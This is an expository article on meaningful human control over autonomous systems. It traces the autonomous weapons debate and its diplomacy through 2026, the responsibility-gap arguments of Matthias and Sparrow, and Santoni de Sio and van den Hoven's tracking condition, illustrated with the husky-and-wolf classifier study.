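# Meaningful human control and the relation between society and automation

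## The debate on autonomous weapons and the first demand for human control (2004 to 2017)

Meaningful human control is the kind and quality of control over an automated system that a person needs to be morally responsible for its effects. The phrase entered diplomacy in 2013, in the debate on weapons that can find and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and software that recommends decisions about people. The idea is that when a machine does something that matters, some person should be able to direct it and should answer for what it does. Working out exactly what this requires has been difficult since the first arguments about weapons.

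### Basic concepts

Automation means using a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do. Engineers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the longer it can pursue a goal without human intervention and the less orderly the surroundings it can handle. A thermostat automates turning a boiler on and off, while a delivery robot that finds its own way around a closed street also has some autonomy. The term applies to functions rather than whole machines, so a military drone may fly itself while a pilot on the ground makes every decision about targets. Philosophers use "autonomy" for a person's ability to govern their own conduct by reasons they accept, and some of the confusion in the weapons debate comes from switching between the two senses.

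An autonomous weapon is a robot weapon that selects and attacks targets after launch without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology at Delft, adopt this definition from earlier writers in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). People still decide to launch the weapon, but they may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

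A sociotechnical system is a device together with the people, infrastructure, rules and institutions through which it works. For an air-defence battery, the system includes the radar, the missiles, the crew and their training, the rules of engagement, and the ministry that wrote the specification. The person at the console may have little control while someone elsewhere in the system has a good deal. Control is also harder to secure in such a system. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that many parties with different interests shape it, and that technical questions about human–machine interaction become entangled with legal and ethical ones.

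Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about or to prevent it, such as an officer's duty to make sure that a crew understands its equipment. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what has already happened, and includes blame, the duty to explain and the duty to pay. A person can have one without the other. A safety engineer who does everything the job demands may deserve no blame for an accident that happens anyway. The worry about autonomous weapons is mostly about backward-looking responsibility, while the remedies are mostly forward-looking duties on the people who design, buy and use these weapons.

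Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven work within design for values, or value-sensitive design, which turns moral values into requirements while engineers are still designing a technology. They argue that ethical aims should shape a technology early, when they can still make a difference, and should be put in a form that engineers can build to. By this standard, a demand for "human control" that doesn't guide designers is inadequate, even if many governments support it.

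### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He wrote about learning machines in general, not specifically about weapons.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer and the operator meet this condition between them. If the operator follows the manual and the machine fails, the manufacturer answers for it. If the operator ignores the manual, the operator does.
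3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, and it does so by rules that no programmer wrote.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict, even in principle, everything that the machine will do.
5. So for some of the harm it causes, neither of them has the control that responsibility requires, and nobody can justly hold either of them responsible.

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no person can fairly answer for it. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such systems, which he considered unrealistic, and facing a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

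He spent most of his effort on the third step, where he described how the programmer's control shrinks from one kind of system to the next. In a program made of explicit rules, a programmer can inspect and correct each rule. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that no one can read as rules. With reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and keeps training while in use, so mistakes in service become part of how it learns.

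The move from the fourth step to the fifth is more open to dispute. Someone who cannot predict a particular error can still foresee that errors will happen, and chooses to put the machine into service anyway. Owners of dangerous animals are in much the same position, and the law has long made them pay for the harm their animals do. Matthias's argument establishes only that the makers and users of a learning machine may not be to blame for its particular acts in the way that people are to blame for their own. How much this matters depends on the sort of responsibility at stake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability, such as strict liability, require only a simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Victims can therefore be compensated even if nobody had full control of the machine,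 but convicting someone of a war crime in those circumstances would make that person a scapegoat.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons used in war. He imagined an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly indicated that they want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A court would try a human pilot who did this, and Sparrow asked whom it should try when the artificial intelligence made the decision.

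He started from the premise that fighting a war justly requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, because an army that kills people and leaves no one responsible denies them the respect that even an enemy deserves. He then considered who that could be.

- **The programmers.** If they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. And if the system really chooses for itself, its choices lie beyond the programmers' control, much as the choices of grown children lie beyond their parents'.
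- **The commanding officer.** Armies do hold officers responsible for shells that go astray. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.
- **The machine.** Responsibility implies that punishment or blame could make sense, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for what such weapons do. Since he thought no one could be, he concluded that using them is wrong. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control everything they do but are too immature to be fully blamed.

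Sparrow's argument is valid for the machine he described, which is autonomous in nearly the philosopher's sense because it acts on reasons of its own. A weapon that compares sensor readings with a stored profile of a tank has no such reasons, and it resembles artillery far more than a child soldier. The officer is again a plausible person to blame for its actions, if the officer knew what the weapon would do in that place and at that time. Sparrow's conclusion therefore weakens as the machine becomes simpler, and the remaining question is what the officer knew. Later writers distinguished several kinds of responsibility gap, but participants in the diplomatic debate of the 2010s mostly expressed a single fear, which Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called an "accountability vacuum".

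### Article 36 and the demand of 2013

Critics also doubted that robots could tell combatants from civilians or judge whether the harm to civilians was proportionate to the military gain. Others, including the Holy See, held that letting a machine control whether a human being lives or dies is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs. Human Rights Watch and allied organisations concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons before armies fielded them.

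Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, gave the campaign a positive demand. From 2013 it circulated papers proposing that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The demand addresses all three objections, since a human who really controls an attack can make the legal distinctions, makes the decision over life and death, and can be held responsible for it afterwards.

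Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning in a briefing paper that Article 36 published in 2016. Abbink and colleagues treat the paper's two premises as the foundation of the whole debate. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that not everything that looks like human control is enough. A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

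The second premise accounts for the word "meaningful" by distinguishing control from presence. Military engineers commonly describe a person as "in the loop" when a system cannot act without that person's input. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why a person in the loop may have little control. The person may be able to affect some part of the process, but not the morally important part. They may lack information, have no real option other than to approve, be unable to react properly under the circumstances, or misunderstand what the system can do. In an example from Abbink and colleagues, a drone pilot with a split second to decide on a strike will rely heavily on the system's recommendation. The pilot is present and causes the strike, but might have no grounds of their own for thinking the target lawful.

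The United States had already chosen different words in November 2012, when Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This resembles Article 36's demand, but it is one department's policy, which that department can revise. "Appropriate" also lets the level of judgement vary with the weapon and the mission, and does not rule out a low level. Finally, a person can complete a judgement in advance, by studying a mission and deciding to launch, while control suggests a continuing ability to affect what happens. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, made a related point in favour of the newer phrase, "meaningful human control". She argued that "control" is more precise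 than talk of loops and less passive than "judgment", and that "meaningful" stresses the quality of the control.

Many governments embraced the phrase more quickly than the call for a ban. Abbink and colleagues offer several explanations. Requiring human control still allows some autonomous functions in weapons, as long as people can control them, so a state could support the requirement without renouncing the technology. Delegates and the public could understand the phrase without technical training, and UNIDIR praised it in 2014 as a "common language for discussion". It also let negotiators discuss what people ought to do without first defining autonomy, on which they had made little progress.

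Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia suggested that a ban on weapons without such control should not be unthinkable. By November 2015, only nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban, according to a Human Rights Watch survey cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) saw broad agreement on the need to retain human control over the critical functions of weapons. In the same year, more than 1,000 researchers in AI and robotics signed an open letter against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

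### What the early definitions required

People close to the talks made the first attempts to define meaningful human control. The least demanding came from UNIDIR, which listed no conditions in its 2014 paper and recommended the concept as an approach to the legal and ethical questions, not as a solution to them.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, set out three conditions for meaningful human control in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively. Like Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre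 held that pushing a button is not enough by itself, and they gave the example of someone who does so by reflex whenever a light comes on. But they also warned against an idealised standard. Bomber crews in the Second World War had little idea where their bombs would land, and a definition strict enough to condemn most weapons in history would not show what is new about autonomous ones.

Roff and Moyes asked for more: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They also wanted control to begin with design and procurement, continue through the attack and end with an inquiry afterwards.

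The two lists agree about information and the quality of the technology, but they differ about what must be possible after launch. Roff and Moyes want someone to be able to intervene, whereas Horowitz and Scharre's conditions can all be met when an informed operator releases a tested weapon, whatever happens next. Lawyers also disagreed about a related question, whether a human must approve each individual attack shortly before it happens.

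No definition prevailed, partly because participants disagreed about the phrase's legal status. Some saw it as a new rule, and others as a convenient way to describe what the laws of war already require of commanders. A precise definition would also have sorted existing weapons into lawful and unlawful ones, and states with automatic air defences did not want theirs classed as unlawful. Vagueness was useful, since Denmark and a far more cautious government could support the same words and mean different things by them. But it also made the phrase hard to apply. Looking back in 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant, and so could not tell which regulations or design guidelines to derive from it.

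### Where the diplomacy stands

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has 128 parties and includes protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the talks from a first mandate in 2013 to the group of governmental experts that the parties set up in 2016. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

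"Meaningful" soon gave way to other qualifiers. In the version of November 2024 the draft included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), of 18 December that year, the nouns had changed places and the prohibition had become a statement of need: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The experts listed measures by which states should secure it:

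- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- effects that the users can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself;
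- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

The measures on this list limit in advance what the weapon can do, so that a commander can know roughly what launching it will lead to. None of them requires a person to approve individual strikes. These limits partly address the officer's problem in Sparrow's argument, and the limit on learning during a mission is directly relevant to Matthias's third step.

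A fuller draft followed in July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the draft's level of detail, including a paragraph that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the targets of others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This limit would exclude a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning, which may be a civilian bus again by the time a weapon detects it.

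At the March session, however, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It argued that existing law does not require the stronger standard of human control and that this standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities.

In the group's last week, in late August and early September, the chair proposed a compromise that replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the old order "human" qualifies both nouns, while in the new order it qualifies only "judgement". Delegates noticed the difference immediately, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could easily be read as requiring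 continuous human control over the weapon's operation. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require, and that human judgement is the critical element. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new, Greece because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

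Participants in the same debate disagreed about what humans should control. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate observed that air defences may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a human to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC, in effect replying to both sides, argued that the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This position is workable for a missile battery guarding a ship at sea, but harder to apply where civilians move about, because the effects then depend on events after the last human decision. Bangladesh had such cases in mind when it warned that "indirect" control should not become merely remote or procedural.

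The group adopted its report by consensus. The formal date was 4 September, but the chair had proposed to stop the clock, and delegates finished in the early hours of the next day. The new word order seems to have survived. According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before the adoption Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and stated its understanding that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. A week later, the chair presented the result to the parties as a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, as recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

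The final version dropped much of the detail around the phrase. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and that the text no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Roff and Moyes had put almost exactly these last four properties at the top of their list ten years earlier. The chair could still cite a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia accepted that human control is important but held that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control.

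The outcome is closer to the American wording of 2012 than to Article 36's of 2013. Under the text, judgement must be human, and the word "meaningful" is gone. Campaigners had already devoted a side event to this loss, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed under the heading "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". But the word "control" remains, six months after Washington rejected "human control". The text is not binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports.

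The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has moved faster, although its resolutions are not binding either. In resolution 80/57, of late 2025, it reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the international campaign coalition, reported that the draft, for which 156 states voted in committee, called on the convention's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a further resolution that this time called for negotiating an instrument. Five states opposed it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The committee sends its texts to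 the full Assembly, usually for a vote in December.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes activists who blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded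 by the end of 2026. The convention's consensus rule still applies, so the governments that pressed for the changes in September can also block whatever the group proposes in 2028.

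## Tracking: a system that responds to human reasons (2018)

Diplomats could agree on the words "human control" without agreeing on what they meant, but an engineer needs a definition to build a controllable machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for one in the debate on free will, where philosophers had long asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. They arrived at two conditions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the human reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one of the people behind the system to understand it and their own responsibility for it.

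### Why they turned to the free will debate

Everything a person does has causes in genes, the brain, upbringing and circumstances, and it can seem unfair to blame someone for an action whose causes began before their birth. Incompatibilists hold that nobody can be responsible for an action that can be fully explained by such causes. Some of them, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), believe that people have a special power to decide independently of these causes. Others, called sceptics, believe that nobody has this power and that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists believe that a person can be responsible for an action that has a complete causal explanation, provided that the causes work in the right way.

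Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven preferred compatibilism because of what each view implies about machines. If responsibility depends on a power that only humans have and that stands outside ordinary causation, nobody seems to be responsible for a decision left to a machine. They note that this idea often lies behind the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. Scepticism does not help either, because it allows no relevant difference between a commander's order and a landslide. For a compatibilist, a machine adds one more link to a causal chain that already had many, so handing it a task need not end anyone's responsibility.

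Present-day compatibilists hold that a free action requires a capacity for rational control. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume required, roughly, only that the action come from the person's own desires and intentions and not from an outside force. That would not have been enough, because people with serious mental disorders also act on their desires, and an operator who presses a button by reflex may well intend to press it.

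Libertarians can also hold that responsibility survives delegation, because the commander freely chose to launch the weapon and is responsible for whatever she could foresee. The case against them is therefore weaker than it looks. The real advantage of compatibilism is that it describes control in terms of how a process works, and that description can also fit a process that runs partly through a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no position on which compatibilist theory of responsibility is correct.

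### Guidance control

They took their account of control from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza distinguished regulative control, the power to do one thing or another, from guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from their own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza argued that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

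An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why they thought so. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. Unknown to him, a demon named Jerry Garcia will force him to play if he shows any sign of not playing. Zappa shows no such sign, so the demon does nothing. Zappa could not have done otherwise, but he plays for his own reasons and seems to do so freely. To check whether he is responding to reasons, we leave the demon out and imagine that Jimi Hendrix walks in and asks him to pick up a guitar. If Zappa would then put the banjo aside, the process that led him to play it is sensitive to reasons.

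Fischer and Ravizza therefore attributed responsiveness to the mechanism, whatever part of a person's psychology actually produces the action, rather than to the whole person. The imagined alternatives only test that mechanism, as an engineer judges a fuse by what it would do under a higher current, so the person does not have to be able to bring them about. This removes the part of Matthias's first premise that made responsibility depend on a free choice among alternatives, but keeps his requirement that the person knew the relevant facts.

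The next problem was how responsive the mechanism has to be. Fischer and Ravizza recall in the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* that they began with weak responsiveness. A weakly responsive mechanism would react to at least one good reason to act otherwise, so even a person with an insane pattern of sensitivity to reasons could qualify as responsible. Strong responsiveness, which means reacting to every such reason, is too strict, because anyone who knowingly does wrong has failed to react to a good reason and would escape blame for that failure.

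Fischer and Ravizza settled on moderate responsiveness. *State of the Art*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on recent compatibilist theories, illustrates it with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, her conduct would make no sense, and the mechanism behind it would not be responsive enough. The mechanism is responsive enough if she would stop for $1,000 or more, and for other reasons of similar weight. This holds even if she would keep dancing after hearing that her mother had been badly hurt, while admitting that she ought to stop. In that case she would recognise the reason, which Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity, but would not act on it, which takes reactivity, and she would be to blame.

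Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast responsible people with an agoraphobic who could help someone in the street without serious risk. He sees that he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. Like Matilda, he recognises a reason and fails to act on it, but she would have acted on many other reasons, whereas hardly any would make him go out. He does not have guidance control over staying in, even though the cause is in his own mind.

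A mechanism can also respond to reasons without being the person's own. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman new preferences and she then reasons well from them. Fischer and Ravizza would not hold her responsible, because she has never taken responsibility for the mechanism. To take responsibility, people must see that their decisions affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and have come to both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility in this sense, and so cannot avoid blame for the outcome by pointing to the coin.

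Critics have asked whether a skilled manipulator could implant these beliefs along with the preferences. Awkwardly, a person who never considers themselves answerable might also escape blame, though people often blame others for that very attitude. Fischer and Ravizza have defended their view on this point. The difficulty matters here because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built tracing from the ownership part of guidance control.

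### Devices as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with mechanisms inside one person's head. To extend their account to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on a view in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, associated with Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that human thinking can include objects outside the brain. If instruments can be part of a person's decision process, so can a targeting computer. One can then apply Fischer and Ravizza's question about a single mind to the officers, operators, interfaces, software and weapon together, and ask whether the process would have led to something different if there had been a strong reason for it.

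Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the conditions for guidance control can apply to autonomous systems if those systems count as part of the mechanism through which people act. They give little argument that the systems do count. Even within one person, it is hard to tell where one mechanism stops and another begins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement objects that Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and have "no principled basis for mechanism individuation". For weapons, the verdict can depend on where one draws the boundary. A missile that cannot recognise a surrender fails on its own, but may pass if the mechanism includes a procedure that permits its launch only against unmanned radar posts far from any troops. Without a rule for drawing the boundary, a manufacturer could draw it wherever it lets the system pass.

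However, the extension does not need a theory of the mind. Anyone who acts with a tool controls the result only if the tool does what their reasons call for. A surgeon with good judgement does not control the incision if her robotic scalpel moves at random, whether the scalpel is part of her mind or a separate object. On this more modest reading, the device's responsiveness is necessary for a person to control the outcome, and the extension is sound. The boundary of the system remains a practical problem, because people who claim that a system is under control have to state which people, rules and devices they mean.

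### From knowledge to control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the word "tracking", and a more exact idea of what responding involves, from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that fit this definition but do not seem to be knowledge.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. It starts to rain, and the BBC fills the time with last year's final between the same players, which Federer also won. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving at match point in the recording and switches off, convinced that he is this year's champion. Play then resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is justified, but it is true only by luck.

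According to Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P when four conditions hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were not true, S would not believe that P.
4. If P were true, S would believe that P.

The viewer does not meet the third condition. If Federer had lost after the rain, the viewer would still believe he had won. A belief that meets all four conditions tracks the truth, the way the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of the room.

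The "if" in the last two conditions is subjunctive, meaning it concerns what would happen in other circumstances. In elementary logic, "if there are children at the target, the sensor reports them" is true whenever there are no children there, so a broken sensor that has never been near a child would satisfy it. The subjunctive version requires that the sensor would report children if they were there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a soldier who relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system must be one that would indicate children if there were any and would not if there were none. They allow for systems that are imperfect or work with probabilities, but people have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

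Whether a system tracks the facts can also depend on who is using it. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than is in the tank. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error and can correct for it, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

For control, they require what they call a dual-tracking relation. The system must follow the morally relevant facts, and it must also follow the moral reasons of the relevant people and put them into effect. A system can do one without the other. A drone might always detect children at a target but strike anyway because nobody designed it to take their presence into account. Another might have firm instructions to spare children but be unable to tell them from adults. In their example, the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, whom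 a commander could in principle lawfully attack. When such facts change the commander's reasons, the system's behaviour must change too.

Under the tracking condition, any system that makes decisions must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many levels, models, programs or devices separate a human being from the final effects. The condition is necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient, because tracing must also hold. A system that happens to respond correctly does not meet the condition if no one can show that it does. The machine does not need moral understanding of its own. A system that fails the condition resembles a person acting under a phobia or a powerful drug, in that human minds cause its behavior but do not rationally control it.

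Later writers have kept the core of this idea. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on turning the two conditions into properties that developers can build, repeats the comparison with a thermometer. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) say that a system tracks a reason when a different reason would have led to different behaviour. This condition is not sufficient, because a car that accelerated whenever a pedestrian stepped into the road would also meet it. The behaviour must also change in the direction that the reason supports, a requirement that is implicit in the thermometer comparison.

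Because the condition holds across any number of intermediate devices, it bears on the lawyers' dispute about whether a human must approve each attack. Peter Asaro insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. M. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they choose targets and weapons beforehand through a proper procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require being close in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures will suffice for every future weapon. They agree with Asaro about the robots of their day, which could not reliably tell an ordinary civilian from one who had apparently joined the armed resistance. If such a robot could start an attack on a chaotic battlefield without supervision, it would not be under meaningful human control.

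### The husky and the wolf

A well-known machine learning experiment shows how a system can give good results while responding to the wrong feature. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, to find out whether people would notice the problem. They used only 20 training pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the experiment differently, describing a system that sorted new pictures without fail until someone noticed the snow.

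The philosophical point still holds after the correction. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 photographs, two classifiers each get 950 right. One looks only for snow, while the other looks at the animal and makes occasional mistakes against any background.

| Photographs (invented figures) | Number | Snow classifier right | Animal classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves in snow | 500 | 500 | 474 |
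| Huskies on grass | 450 | 450 | 429 |
| Huskies in snow | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |

Both classifiers are 95 per cent accurate, but the snow classifier gets every husky in snow wrong. To track the animals, a classifier would have to label wolves, but not huskies, as wolves across a wide range of backgrounds, including ones that do not occur in the test. The snow classifier would also call a wolf on grass a husky, but the test cannot reveal that error because it contains no such picture. If all 1,000 photographs had snow in them and half showed huskies, the snow classifier would get 500 right, which is no better than chance. The animal classifier would get 944 right if its error rates stayed the same.

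Accuracy is an average over the cases someone happened to collect, while tracking concerns what the system would do in other cases that matter. The average can hide a complete failure on a small group of cases. If a ranger used the snow classifier in a device meant to drive off wolves and leave dogs alone, whether an animal was somebody's dog would not affect what the device did in winter.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a classifier that sorted real messages from two online discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism. It scored 94.0 per cent on test messages from the same collection, partly by using header information and authors' names, but only 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere about the same subjects. When the researchers removed many of these misleading clues by hand and retrained it, its score on the original test fell to 88.6 per cent and its score on the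 web pages rose to 69.0, so a buyer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

To test whether people could spot the problem with the huskies, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning. Eight answers were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the background as a possible factor in its answers. The researchers then showed them the same pictures with explanations marking the parts of each image that had led to the answer. This time three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the background. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and some students may have changed their minds because they were answering the same questions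 a second time. Still, more than a third of a fairly expert group at first trusted a system whose answers did not depend on the animals. This supports the demand that tracking be verifiable, because a person who sees only the answers may be unable to tell what the system is responding to.

### What the condition leaves open

The definition of tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this to be decided case by case, based on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. The relevant person may be far from the controls. A car that keeps to the speed limit when its driver is late and wants to go faster may still be under meaningful human control, because it follows the reasons of the legislators who set the limit.

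Which reasons matter depends on the setting too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey traffic rules and should sometimes follow unwritten conventions that reflect road users' interests, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. The car can ignore the laws of armed conflict, but a weapon cannot. Choosing which reasons matter is a moral decision, so two engineers could agree about everything a car does and still disagree about whether it is under control, because only one of them thinks it should make room for merging traffic where no law requires it.

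Baum and colleagues observe that what meaningful control requires depends on whose reasons, and which ones, a system has to track. Later writers responded by ranking reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour, and by separating the reasons that move people from those that should. The original condition left these questions open, which is defensible because a morally important kind of control can hardly do without moral premises. But engineers cannot derive a specification from the condition until somebody supplies those premises, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had themselves criticised the diplomats' phrase for giving designers too little guidance. If a company were free to supply those premises itself, it could simply list the reasons its product already tracks.

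Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the required degree of responsiveness to vary, so that a robot working in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one working in a shop. Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard is of little use here because they designed it for deciding whether people are to blame, so it has to be low enough for wrongdoers to meet. Matilda ignores her injured mother but still has guidance control, because she would respond to other reasons, such as a large enough bribe. Some critics of Fischer and Ravizza find it odd that responsiveness to other reasons should confirm a person's control over ignoring this one. Applying the same standard to machines would be dangerous, since a weapon that responded sensibly to most things but ignored a white flag might count as moderately responsive. Designers need to set a separate threshold for each important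 reason rather than rely on a high average across all of them.

### The commander who orders an unlawful attack

Suppose an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. A commander knows this and uses the weapon anyway, in an unlawful attack that brings her the military advantage she wanted. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this weapon is under meaningful human control. It fails to respond to many important moral reasons, but it responds to her reasons and to the features of the surroundings that she wants it to respond to. She also knew what it would do. The attack is a deliberate crime, and she clearly committed it.

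On their view, meaningful human control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, and it offers no protection against evil controllers. Supporters of Article 36's demand had expected control to help keep attacks legal, as well as to help establish responsibility for them. A person in control can distinguish soldiers from civilians but may choose not to. Control makes it possible to punish the commander fairly, but preventing the attack depends on the law, discipline and her own conscience.

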